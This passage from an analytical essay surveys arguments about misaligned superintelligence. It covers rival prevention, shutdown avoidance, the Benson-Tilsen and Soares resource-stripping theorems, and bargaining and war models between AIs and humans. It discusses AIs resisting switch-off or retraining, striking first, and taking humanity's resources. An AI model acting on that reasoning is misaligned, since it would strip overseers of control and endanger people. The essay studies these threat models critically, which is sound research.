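Even people who cannot interfere with the AI could build another one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give this considerable weight. In an online companion to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a new superintelligence with a great many strange preferences, and living, happy and free humans are not the best way to satisfy any of them. It has no particular desire to get rid of humanity. But at least some of its preferences are open-ended, so it would rather share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible, ideally none.

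The humans who built a misaligned AI can presumably build another. The second AI would probably have different goals, and might force the first to share resources or even destroy it. Yudkowsky and Soares call preventing this an urgent goal "with a deadline that the ASI doesn't control" (ASI means artificial superintelligence), because other laboratories set their own schedules. A young AI might have to act before it was ready. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to stop competing projects, including its own developer's, and then either permanently remove humanity's ability to build competitors or become so strong that no competitor could threaten it. They are not sure it could become that strong, because some attacks may always take a lot of resources to defend against.

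Preventing rivals would bring the AI much closer to dominance than blocking its off switch would. Blocking the switch protects the AI from interference with itself. To prevent rivals, the AI would have to control what people elsewhere may build, for as long as anyone could build a rival. That lasting power over what humans can do in at least one part of life would be dominance, even if the AI let people run everything else.

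Some people hope for a balance among several superintelligences, so that none becomes dominant. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the same reasoning applies to a coalition. Once its members have agreed how to divide the resources, they share an interest in keeping out any new superintelligences that humans might build.

The argument is weaker for some narrow goals than for others. It applies only if the goal lasts long enough, or demands enough, for a rival to get in the way, as a paperclip maximiser's goal clearly does. The coffee robot has no reason to care what anyone builds next year, and a machine that will finish its proof this afternoon is at little risk from a laboratory that needs eighteen months to build a rival.

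I also doubt that every human counts as a threat in this sense. Few people could build a superintelligence, and those few depend on specialised chips from a small number of factories. An AI could remove most of the danger by controlling those factories, and leave nearly everyone alone. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that this plan is too fragile. They expect a superintelligence to prefer reliable plans, especially ones in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions, and billions of people with an industrial civilisation will keep making decisions. I think their argument gives an AI with an open-ended goal a strong reason to take control of AI development from humans, but a weaker reason to kill everyone, because that depends on whether killing people would be safer and take fewer resources than watching them.

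### An AI that is unsure of its goal

In the preprint *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that even an AI with a benevolent goal can have a reason to avoid human override, because it could make an override less likely without harming the people it cares about. Clark makes an exception for agents that are unsure of their own objective, which under certain conditions would prefer to leave the final decision to humans.

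Russell's own proposal relies on this exception. In the 2019 debate he said that the trouble comes from giving machines a fixed objective and treating it as known, and that a machine unsure of its objective should avoid interfering with parts of the world whose value is unclear to it. Suppose the coffee robot's goal is now to give the person what they want, but it is unsure what that is. In 98 cases out of 100, the person wants the coffee and leaves the robot alone. In the other two, the person has noticed something wrong, perhaps a child in the way, and reaches for the switch. Delivering the coffee in those cases counts as −1, as bad as it is normally good.

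If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected payoff is 0.98, because it delivers the coffee in the good cases and does nothing in the bad ones. If it blocks the switch, it acts in the bad cases too, and its expected payoff is 0.98 − 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.955. The robot now has a reason of its own to let people stop it, because leaving the switch alone has the higher expected payoff.

This works only if the robot thinks it can learn something from the person's interference. A robot that believes a toddler is playing with the switch learns nothing when the switch moves, and it will again want to block the switch. The same is true of a robot that has become certain, rightly or wrongly, of what the person wants. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, regards building capable agents that people can reliably shut down as more an engineering problem than a philosophical one, though he urges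 philosophers and decision theorists to work on it too.

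## The view that indifference is enough to cause catastrophe

People who expect an AI to resist control think it would act against humans because of what they might do to it. A different argument is that an AI could destroy humanity even if humans posed no threat to it, just by taking things it had other uses for. Humans need land, water, sunlight and breathable air, and their bodies contain matter and energy that an AI could use.

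Yudkowsky's 2008 remark about your atoms comes from a passage about an AI that has mastered molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He wrote that such an AI "need not bother with marching robot armies or blackmail or subtle economic coercion". These are mostly ways of making people do something, and this AI doesn't need people to do anything. It could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, which would kill us unless the goal took specific account of living things.

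Nobody has built nanotechnology of this kind, but the argument doesn't depend on it. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) dismissed the robot rebellion, in which machines come to resent their low status, as science fiction. They argued that humans need scarce resources to survive, and that AIs may have other uses for those resources. Superintelligent AIs with robots could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. People would then die of hunger and cold, even if no machine used the atoms in their bodies.

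### Horses and cows

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares considers why an AI with no interest in humans wouldn't leave them alone. Living things store a good deal of energy, which is why animals eat plants and each other, and an AI could burn that energy to achieve its goals sooner. Taking nonliving resources could also kill everyone. For example, if the AI enclosed the sun in solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. Soares also cites the threat of a rival superintelligence.

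Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that a ruined climate was a more plausible and more important danger than a captured sun. An AI that industrialised as fast as it could would need only a very large number of factories to wreck the human habitat with their by-products.

A common objection is that people have great power over cows and haven't killed them all. Soares answers that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car. He thinks so many cows survive because we don't yet know how to turn their parts into anything more useful to us than a cow. People are trying to grow meat in labs, and if they succeed, the cow population might collapse too.

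Cattle farming is a form of dominance, since farmers decide when cows eat, breed and die, but it is only a means to milk and beef. Farmers would stop if there were a cheaper way to produce them. Replacing horses with cars was closer to disregard, because the people who bought cars had nothing against horses and didn't want to control them more strictly.

There are still plenty of horses, because some people like having them around. Soares accepts that an AI wouldn't kill us if it enjoyed having us around more than it would enjoy whatever it could make out of us. But he thinks that making an AI care about us even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. Christiano disagreed. He thought the gain from killing people was so small that even a very slight preference for keeping them alive would outweigh it, and that an AI could plausibly end up with such a preference in many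 ways. He thought an AI with no preference at all might kill us for resources, but he considered this less likely than deaths in a conflict, or deaths caused by some preference the AI did have about humans or the Earth.

Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that is utterly indifferent, and that this wasn't enough to show that we will all probably die. People can therefore agree on what would follow if an AI were utterly indifferent while disagreeing about how likely that is. Several years earlier, Soares had helped work out the consequences of such indifference mathematically.

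### A universe made of regions

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, wrote *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* with contributions from Soares. Benson-Tilsen had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares directed at the time, as MIRI explained in its announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015).

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that we may be able to prove some things about a mind much cleverer than ours. They point out that someone who plays chess against a very strong program can't predict its next move but can predict quite confidently who will win. They similarly hope to predict that a powerful agent will gather resources, without predicting how.

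Their universe consists of separate regions, and time passes in steps. Each region has a state, which covers everything in it. At each step the agent has a pool of resources, assigns some of them to the regions, and chooses an action in every region. The resources assigned to a region determine which actions the agent can take there. The action and the region's current state determine the region's next state and the resources it returns to the agent. The agent adds these to the resources it held back to form the next pool. Regions affect one another only through this pool, for instance when ore from one region becomes machinery in another.

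Resources in this model can include technologies that make new actions available, as well as matter and energy. The model can also represent space travel by assuming that the agent's actions have no effect in a distant region until it has acquired and spent the resources needed to get there.

The agent's utility depends only on the final state of the universe and is the sum of its utilities for the separate regions, as in the formula given earlier. From the strategies its resources allow, the agent chooses the one that leads to the final state with the highest utility. It is indifferent to a region if its utility for that region is constant.

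Indifference to a region is slightly different from indifference to the people in it. A machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips anywhere gives no weight to humans, but it is not indifferent to the region where they live, because paperclips there would count toward its goal. A machine whose goal counts only the paperclips in its own warehouse is indifferent to the human region in the full mathematical sense.

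### Cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action "null" if the agent gets nothing out of the region beyond what it put in. A non-null action yields something new. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that has no lasting cost and brings in something extra. If the agent puts a set of resources R into the region at some step and gets back the set R′, the definition requires that

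R′ ⊇ R at every step, and R′ contains something that is not in R at one step or more.

A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no starting resources. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources the plan leaves idle.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make and later return it. Taken strictly, their definition requires every action to return what went into it, so it excludes the panels unless one time step covers both making them and recovering the energy. The theorems therefore apply to fewer cases than the name suggests, though this doesn't affect the reasoning behind them.

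### The three theorems

Call the region where humans live h.

**Theorem 1.** If the agent is indifferent to h, and some optimal strategy is compatible with a cheap lunch in h, then there is an optimal strategy that includes a non-null action in h.

If an agent adds the cheap lunch to an optimal strategy that gets nothing from h, every other region ends up exactly as before, because the lunch uses only idle resources and returns them. Region h may end up in a different state, but the agent is indifferent to that state. The total utility is therefore unchanged, and the new strategy is also optimal.

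This shows only that the agent's utility function gives it no reason to prefer taking the resources or leaving them. Even so, to be sure that the agent would stay out of h, one would have to check that h contained no cheap lunch compatible with any of the agent's optimal strategies.

**Theorem 2.** Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the regions other than h without taking anything from h. Suppose a compatible cheap lunch in h would supply the resources for a plan that gets utility v from those other regions. If the agent is indifferent to h and v > u, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in h.

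The proof is one line of arithmetic. Let c be the agent's constant utility for region h. A strategy that takes nothing from h has a total utility of at most u + c, whereas the plan with the lunch has v + c. Since

v + c > u + c,

no strategy that takes nothing from h can be the best. The resources now do some good elsewhere, which breaks the tie in Theorem 1. If the agent left h alone, it would lose at least v − u, and nothing in its utility function would make up for the loss. Interference is therefore necessary for an optimal strategy, whereas under Theorem 1 it was merely harmless to the agent's goal.

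**Theorem 3.** Suppose the agent cares about h to a limited extent. Let Δ be the difference in its utility between the best and worst possible states of h. If v > u + Δ, every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in h.

The worst case for interference is that the lunch leaves h in its worst state, when the agent could have left it in its best. Interference is still the better choice, because

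v + min U(h) > u + Δ + min U(h) = u + max U(h).

For example, suppose the agent can get 100 units of utility from the other regions without touching region h, and 103 if it uses h's resources. An indifferent agent takes the resources. So does an agent whose utility depends on h by at most 2 units, since it gains 3 and can't lose more than 2. If its utility depends on h by as much as 5 units, the theorem no longer applies, and whether the agent takes the resources depends on how much damage that would do to h.

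None of the theorems implies a catastrophe. A non-null action could be as small as picking an apple, and buying ore from the inhabitants at a fair price would also count. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that arguments for existential risk from AI have to show not just that agents will pursue resources, but that they will do so to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. He notes that most of us pursue money but few of us rob banks. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on an example, rather than a theorem, to show an agent taking nearly everything.

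### The Bit Universe

In the Bit Universe, every region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. 0 and 1 stand for two kinds of order, and X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region that is 0 or 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. Its utility for a region is the number of 1s there, multiplied by a weight that reflects how much it cares about that region.

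In a simple example, there are two regions with four bits each. The agent's warehouse has a weight of 1, and each 1 in it is a finished paperclip. The human region has a weight of 0. The warehouse starts as 0000, and the human region starts as 1010, which we can suppose is how the people there like it. The agent starts with no energy.

If it left the human region alone, it would have to burn parts of its own warehouse for energy. It could burn two bits and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s, for a utility of 2. It does better with the bits next door:

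| Moment | Warehouse | Human region | Energy held | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0000 | 1010 | 0 | 0 |
| After burning one bit of the human region | 0000 | X010 | 1 | 0 |
| After spending the energy in the warehouse | 1000 | X010 | 0 | 1 |
| After three more rounds | 1111 | XXXX | 0 | 4 |

Here u = 2 and v = 4. Burning a bit takes no resources and yields one unit of energy, so it is a free lunch, and Theorem 2 applies. Every optimal strategy burns the whole human region, because four 1s in the warehouse require four units of energy, and the agent can't get any of that energy from the warehouse without losing a paperclip. The region would have ended the same way if it had started as 0000 or 1111, because the agent has no preference about how the human bits are arranged and uses them all as fuel.

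Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove the general result for regions of any size. If the agent is indifferent only to h, and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as h has bits, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in h, or all but one.

Giving the human region a small weight doesn't save it. If the human region has a weight of 1 and the warehouse has a weight of 3, the agent loses utility when it burns a 1 in the human region, but it gains more from each unit of energy it uses in the warehouse. It still burns all four human bits, for a utility of 12, because the best it could do while sparing the two human 1s is 11.

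Suppose instead that the weights are reversed, so the agent cares more about the human region. It now burns most of the warehouse and spends two units of energy turning the human region into 1111, but the people there wanted 1010. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent doesn't leave the human region alone, whatever its weights. Soares makes a similar point in the discussion of his 2023 post. He thinks an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but might then build an optimised facsimile of humanity, which he doesn't count as sparing us.

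Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that human designers would presumably set the weights and could easily give the human region a large one. Resources would then flow into it, which doesn't sound so bad. But as the reversed weights in the example show, a large weight helps people only if the agent scores their region by something they want. An agent that counts 1s has a stronger incentive to overwrite 1010 if the weight is high. Thorstad is more convincing when he says that the theorems don't show that the agent's preferences will differ so much from ours. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume this, citing Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

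### Whether there is more energy elsewhere

The physicist Frank Tipler has claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that such an agent might get much more from the rest of the universe than from the Earth. It may be easier, for example, to cool computers in space or to collect sunlight in the asteroid belt. But the agent can take both the asteroids and the Earth. To show that it will spare the Earth, someone has to argue that stripping the planet would use up more resources than it brought in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is hard to support, given how readily humans already extract a surplus from the Earth.

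This is a good answer if the agent always has a use for more energy. If it doesn't, the Bit Universe shows that Tipler could be right. If we add a third region of four asteroid bits, to which the agent is also indifferent, the asteroids can supply all four units of energy that the warehouse needs. Then u and v are both 4, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply. By Theorem 1, the agent may burn the human region, but it can do equally well by burning the asteroids and leaving the humans alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid this case by assuming that the agent cares about every region except h, which leaves no spare fuel elsewhere.

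With a second empty warehouse, the agent needs eight units of energy, and it burns the asteroids and the humans. Filling enough empty warehouses will use up any number of asteroids. Abundance therefore protects people only if there is more than the agent can use, which can happen with a bounded goal. For example, if the warehouse had started as 1110, one unit of energy would have been enough to fill it. With an open-ended goal, the agent always has some further use for the human region, though it might be a very small one.

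The model also puts no limit on the agent's time or attention. The agent can act in every region at every step, and only the final state counts, so work in the human region never delays work elsewhere. (Thorstad's restatement adds up utility over all the time steps, so delay would lower the total.) A real AI might have better places to send its first machines, which could give people a long reprieve. But an agent with an open-ended goal would have a reason to turn to the human region later, unless that would use more resources than it yielded.

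### Other assumptions in the model

A doctoral student who summarised the paper in *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* described the hypothesis of instrumental convergence as proven within a toy model. A commenter objected that the hypothesis can't be proven because it isn't a mathematical fact. Mathematicians can only build toy models in which something like it happens, the commenter argued, and then ask how much the result depends on the details and how closely the model resembles the real world. The student agreed. The commenter also expected the result to hold in a wide range of toy models, which is plausible because the proofs are so simple. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial.

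The agent in the model always finds the best strategy available. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this makes it more or less omniscient, and that a real system, which has to rely on approximations, might never discover how to strip a region. They claim only that a powerful system of roughly this kind would very probably do so if it could work out how. The result also depends on the agent wanting the best outcome. An agent that accepted any plan with a utility of at least 2 could finish two paperclips with its own bits and leave the humans alone. But the plan that burns the human region also meets that threshold, so the agent might choose it anyway.

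Another assumption is that regions are separable, meaning that the value of one region never depends on what happens in another and that nothing moves between regions except resources the agent transfers. This fits a goal of counting paperclips but not one of selling them, because a paperclip is worth more to the agent if there is a customer to buy it, which gives the agent some reason to keep customers alive. On the other hand, real factories produce smoke and heat that spread. Christiano's ruined climate could kill people even if the AI never acted in their region, and the model cannot represent this.

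The theorems don't assume that conflict uses no resources. If people destroy the machines that the agent sends into their region, the agent gets back less than it used, so its actions aren't a "cheap lunch" and the theorems don't apply. The Bit Universe does make this assumption, since the human bits don't resist. If the agent had to use a unit of energy on defence for each bit it burned, it would gain nothing by burning them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may be the easiest way to get humans' resources as long as the agent isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Their prediction that it will strip the region applies to an agent with a decisive advantage.

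Thorstad's broadest complaint is that the result adds little to what we already knew. He cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning, so he finds it unsurprising that an agent that cares nothing for humans would treat them badly. The arguments he is criticising are supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including many that do care about people. This is a fair criticism of a general theory of power-seeking, but it matters less for an AI with a narrow goal that leaves humans out, because that AI would not care about them.

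He also doubts that anything clever enough to overpower humanity would have such a crude goal. In his 2026 paper he describes asking GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then used an example of Russell's, asking whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, and it gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models understand what people mean by such a request, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do after training had given it a different goal. A system can understand human wishes without giving them any weight.

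### The motive for taking the region

In the Bit Universe, an agent with no hostility toward humans and no wish to rule them takes over the human region completely to gain four paperclips. Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow only weights of zero or more in this model, so no agent can prefer fewer 1s in the human region for its own sake. If the warehouse were already full, a hostile agent would still have a reason to burn the human bits, but the indifferent agent would not. The indifferent agent also gets no utility from humans obeying it.

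Submitting to a misaligned AI might help people survive if the AI wanted subjects or needed workers, since it would then have a reason to keep some of them alive. An agent like the one in the Bit Universe has no use for submission, because the human region is equally useful to it as fuel whether or not the people there obey.

Still, the agent in the model can reach into the human region from the start, and nobody there can stop it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't explain how an AI would get into that position. A weaker AI, like the one that drained the marsh, could still do harm, but people could switch it off. An AI could strip the whole planet only if people couldn't stop it, or if they let it continue until they no longer could. An AI might seek that much power to protect its goal, or people might hand it over for ordinary commercial reasons, and in either case indifference would then be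 enough to cause catastrophe.

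## The view that a misaligned AI would trade with humans, avoid them or ignore them

The agent in the Bit Universe takes over the human region because nobody there can punish it for doing so. A real AI would, at least for a while, face people who could cut its power, refuse to sell it chips, or fight. Some people think a misaligned AI in that position would usually serve its own goal better by staying at peace with humans, even if it gave no weight to their welfare.

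### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

One argument for this view is that creatures with conflicting interests often live near each other without either side exterminating or enslaving the other, and humans and AIs might do the same.

An AI might keep people around because they were useful, or might be one day. If it wanted to collect rare orchids, for example, it could work out where they grow and pay people to pick them. Similarly, humans could probably wipe out bees, which sting us, but we protect them because we need them to pollinate our crops. In Ethiopia, wolves wander among gelada monkeys and leave the young alone, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents.

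Humans and jellyfish can harm each other, but divers generally swim away or dive somewhere else. Rival companies, and even rival gangs, often look for new customers rather than try to destroy each other, because a desperate opponent can do a lot of damage. Similarly, an AI that competed with humans for electricity might find it easier to build its own generators than to seize theirs.

Most people never think about plankton, and an AI that only wanted to make art for its own appreciation might have as little to do with humans.

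A far more capable AI could presumably get rid of people more easily, but it could also avoid them more easily or find more ways to cooperate. Similarly, divers with a weapon that killed whole schools of jellyfish might also have one that dealt with just the jellyfish in front of them, and most would be content with that. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, has asked why humans don't trade with ants. Ants could do useful work in very small spaces, and the main obstacle seems to be that we can't talk to them, which wouldn't be a problem between an AI and humans.

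Greater capability doesn't by itself favour attack, but the argument's conclusion, that the chance of catastrophe stays about where it has been between species, doesn't follow. Divers have to make some effort to avoid jellyfish on every dive, but would have to exterminate them only once. If extermination became easy enough, it could take less effort overall than avoidance, even though avoidance had become easier too.

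The historical record also depends on which species we count. Plankton mostly live in places people don't want to use, but many rainforest animals lived on land people wanted for farming. Those animals fared much worse, although hardly anyone disliked them. Indifference to a species becomes harmful once its habitat becomes useful. An AI that wanted to make the Earth a perfect sphere would be a disaster for us. An AI that wanted to master the board game Go exhaustively might be one too, because Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the AI could always use more computing resources.

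People might not be free even if they and the AI both benefited from their relationship. An AI could domesticate humans, as humans have domesticated cats. A pet cat no longer has to hunt and may well be better off, but its owner dominates it as much as a farmer dominates cattle.

### Getting rich instead of taking over

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI, uses economics to reach a similar conclusion. He argues that trying to take over the world is risky, and that an AI strong enough to have a good chance of success could instead become far richer than any human by selling its labour on the open market. In his view, getting rid of humans would then be an extra expense.

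Barnett argues that if people are slow and unintelligent compared with AIs, they are easy to defeat but also not much of a threat. Similarly, Jeff Bezos has no need to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his position.

The AI might still want what people own. Barnett answers that AIs would want secure property rights, since other AIs could rob them too. Societies don't confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80, partly because everyone else would worry about being next. Older AIs overtaken by newer models would be in much the same position as humans, so they would have reason to support laws that protect owners whose labour is no longer worth much. People could live on investments and pensions, as many retired people already do.

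The comparison with pensioners is weaker than it looks, because most people expect to be old one day, but an AI will never be human. AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours, just as slave-owning societies protected some people's property while treating other people as property. Barnett may be right to doubt that AIs would naturally unite against humans, but they wouldn't need to unite to adopt a rule that left humans out.

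An AI could also behave well only until it had more to gain from behaving badly, like Bostrom's machine for calculating pi. Until then, it would look just like the law-abiding AI that Barnett describes. The comparison with Bezos also leaves out the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise, which is that humans might build a rival superintelligence. A minimum-wage worker can't create a comparable rival to Bezos.

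Barnett doesn't claim that peace is certain. He estimates about a 5% chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction, assuming that AI at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution arrives this century.

### The bargaining range

Political scientists have a precise version of the claim that both sides can do better by compromising than by fighting. James Fearon set out the standard model in 1995. The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to conflict between humans and AIs with broadly human-level power.

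Let everything in dispute be worth 1, and let the winner of a war take all of it. The AI wins with probability p. Fighting loses the AI an amount a and loses humans an amount h, whoever wins. The AI can therefore expect p − a from a war, and humans can expect 1 − p − h. A settlement that gives the AI a share x is better for both sides than fighting if

p − a < x < p + h.

Suppose the AI would win a war with probability 0.8, and each side would lose 0.1 of the total at stake by fighting. The AI can expect 0.7 from war, and humans can expect 0.1. Any settlement that gives the AI between 0.7 and 0.9 is better for both. If they agree on 0.8, for example, each side gets 0.1 more than it could expect from war. The range is as wide as the total loss from fighting, so if war is wasteful, some settlement is always better for both sides. In Goldstein's version, war destroys a fixed share of whatever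 the winner gets. If that share is a fifth, the range runs from 0.64 to 0.84.

This doesn't require the AI to care about humans, or either side to be generous. But the model compares settlements only with war, not with what humans have today. The most humans can get in a settlement is 1 − p + a, which is 0.3 here. If they control 0.95 of everything today, every settlement in the first range takes at least 0.65 away from them. If p were 0.99 and the AI would lose only 0.01 by fighting, it would concede at most 0.02.

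Barnett thinks that a small share could still be a good outcome. If AIs developed the whole universe, 0.01% of it might make every human vastly richer than today. But people would have to survive until then. 0.01% of Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of East Timor, while farming now uses about a third of all land. An AI in a hurry to expand might also want the resources that people are using more in the early years than at any later time.

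Humans could try to improve their bargaining position by making war more damaging to the AI. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) mentions a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI values if it took over. This would raise the AI's expected losses from war, and so the share humans can demand, but only if the system can destroy enough and the AI believes it will.

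Bargaining also requires the AI to treat humans as a party worth bargaining with. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war*, Goldstein's online introduction to his paper, had always pictured AI doom as something like a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate. The comparison works quite well for an AI that disregards humans, like the one that drained the marsh without ever threatening the villagers or making them an offer. But people who still have power over an AI can make it take them into account if they notice what it is doing in time.

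### Why the two sides might fight anyway

If a settlement is always available, wars need explaining. One explanation is that the two sides disagree about who would win.

Suppose an AI and humans are in dispute over resources worth 1 in total, and each side would lose 0.1 by going to war. The AI puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while humans put the AI's chance at 0.5. The AI expects 0.7 from fighting, so it won't accept less in a settlement. Humans expect 0.4, so they won't let the AI have more than 0.6. No settlement satisfies both, because their estimates differ by 0.3 and the war would destroy only 0.2. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) conclude in *Causes of War* that when the parties have different information about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

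Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree often about who would win a war between them. Armies can study earlier wars, but there has never been a war between humans and AIs. People can't work out an AI's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test, and many may assume that a machine could never beat them. An AI could correct them by demonstrating what it can do, but the demonstration might do serious harm or use up an advantage. If an AI showed that it could break into a military network, for instance, people would fix the flaw.

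Two sides that agree about the odds of winning a war may still fight if those odds are changing. Suppose there are resources worth 1 to divide this year and another 1 next year, and whoever wins a war this year takes both. The AI's chance of winning is 0.2 now but will be 0.8 next year. As before, each side loses 0.1 if there is a war.

| What happens | Humans get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 1.5 | 0.3 |
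| Humans take 0.8 in both years | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Humans take everything this year, and the AI renegotiates next year | at most 1.3 | at least 0.7 |

Both sides would rather divide the resources in both years, with 0.8 for humans and 0.2 for the AI, than fight. But next year the AI could expect 0.7 from a war, so it would no longer accept 0.2. Humans can foresee that even if the AI gives them everything this year, they can expect at most 1.3 over the two years, while attacking now is worth 1.5. So they attack, although the AI would gladly have promised them more. An AI that expects this attack has a reason to strike first.

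This is a commitment problem, since a good deal exists but nobody can rely on it. How serious the problem is depends heavily on how fast power shifts. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 0.4, humans could still get as much as 0.7 next year, for a total of 1.7, and peace could be better than war. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that bargaining can often prevent war when power shifts gradually. He worries that AI capabilities will instead jump, because new abilities appear suddenly as systems grow or because AIs start to improve themselves. States have attacked before to prevent a shift in power. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

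Some compromises would themselves shift the balance of power. An AI that agreed to have an off switch would be weaker in later bargaining, and one that humans allowed to improve itself, even within limits, would become stronger. The two sides would therefore be negotiating over what determines how well each can enforce the agreement.

An AI might be able to bind its future self in ways that people can't. DiGiovanni raises this possibility for bargaining between AIs in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. Such commitments could also help humans, because the problem in the example above is that nobody can trust the AI's promise. However, people would need a way to check the commitment, which is hard while AI systems are so opaque. The AI would also have to trust human promises, which a new government or a new owner could withdraw.

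Goldstein's suggestions include measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow. He also considers giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica. Human armies have often limited their wars by stopping at a coastline or sparing cities, but it is hard to agree on such limits with an enemy that has no coastline or cities.

### Many small deals

Salib and Goldstein think the law could help with the commitment problem. At present, an AI is its owner's property. The owner has a strong reason to switch off or retrain a misaligned system, and the AI has a reason to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which, whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, although both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, and attacks by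 humans include switching the AI off or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides can't solve this with a treaty, because no court would survive to enforce it against the winner. A legal right not to be deleted wouldn't be reliable either. It would make humans worse off whenever they wanted to delete a system, so an AI would expect them to revoke it eventually.

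Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations already can. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goal. Courts can enforce a deal of that size. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals bring each side 5,001, slightly more than it would get from a successful surprise attack, and each further deal makes peace more attractive.

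This calculation gives future deals the same weight as present ones. Discounting future deals would generally mean that more of them were needed, as Salib and Goldstein say, but with a steep enough discount no number would be enough. If there is a 0.1% chance after each deal that trade ends for good, the expected total from trade can never exceed 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and a surprise attack is worth more. For trade to be worth more, the chance has to stay below 0.06%. That might be realistic if humans and AIs made billions of small deals, but much less so if the AI expected to outgrow human help within a few years.

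Trade also does not remove the possibility that both sides attack. An AI that expects humans to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so it will still attack, and the same is true of humans who expect the AI to attack. Peace requires each side to expect the other to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein think law could help create this expectation. They would still deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely, because AIs that did so could suddenly shift the balance of power.

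They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is reasonable evidence that commerce changes how people treat their neighbours, but neither group could have replaced the other with cheap machines.

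### Partners or resources

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and AIs might keep trading even if AIs were better than humans at every job, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour will still pay an accountant $300 to do them, since doing them herself would cost her $500 in earnings.

Proponents of this view give the example of an AI with the narrow, open-ended goal of discovering as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its computers better than any human technician, but controlling the repair robots would take computing time that it could spend finding primes. So it has people do the repairs and gives them something in return, perhaps the formula for a vaccine. Because there are infinitely many primes, it will always have a better use for its computing time than repairs.

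Whether the AI would employ people depends on which resource it is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can still employ them. But people do need energy, and if energy limits the search for primes, Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage shows that an AI can gain more from trading with people than from having nothing to do with them, but not that trading is better than taking what they have. Suppose human technicians save the AI computing time worth 5 units a year, while the land and power stations that people use would be worth 8. If the losses from a war, spread over the following years, come to 4 units a year, attacking gains the AI only 4 units a year, so it does better to trade. Attacking becomes the better option once robots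 reduce the value of human help to 2, or once the AI is so strong that a war would lose it only 1 unit a year.

An AI with a bounded goal would have much less reason to fight. Suppose an AI needs 5% of the disputed resources to finish a proof and has no use for the rest. A settlement that gives it 5% would let it finish for certain, whereas fighting would give it at best a 0.8 chance of getting what it needs. It would also have little reason to demand more as it became stronger, provided people left its 5% alone. Humans could keep the other 95% and trust the AI's promise, if they could be sure that its goal was bounded.

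## Whether a narrow goal can be met with little power

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun first answered the coffee robot example by saying that the robot would have no reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee. If the same is true of narrow goals in general, an AI with such a goal would need power only briefly, and perhaps not much of it.

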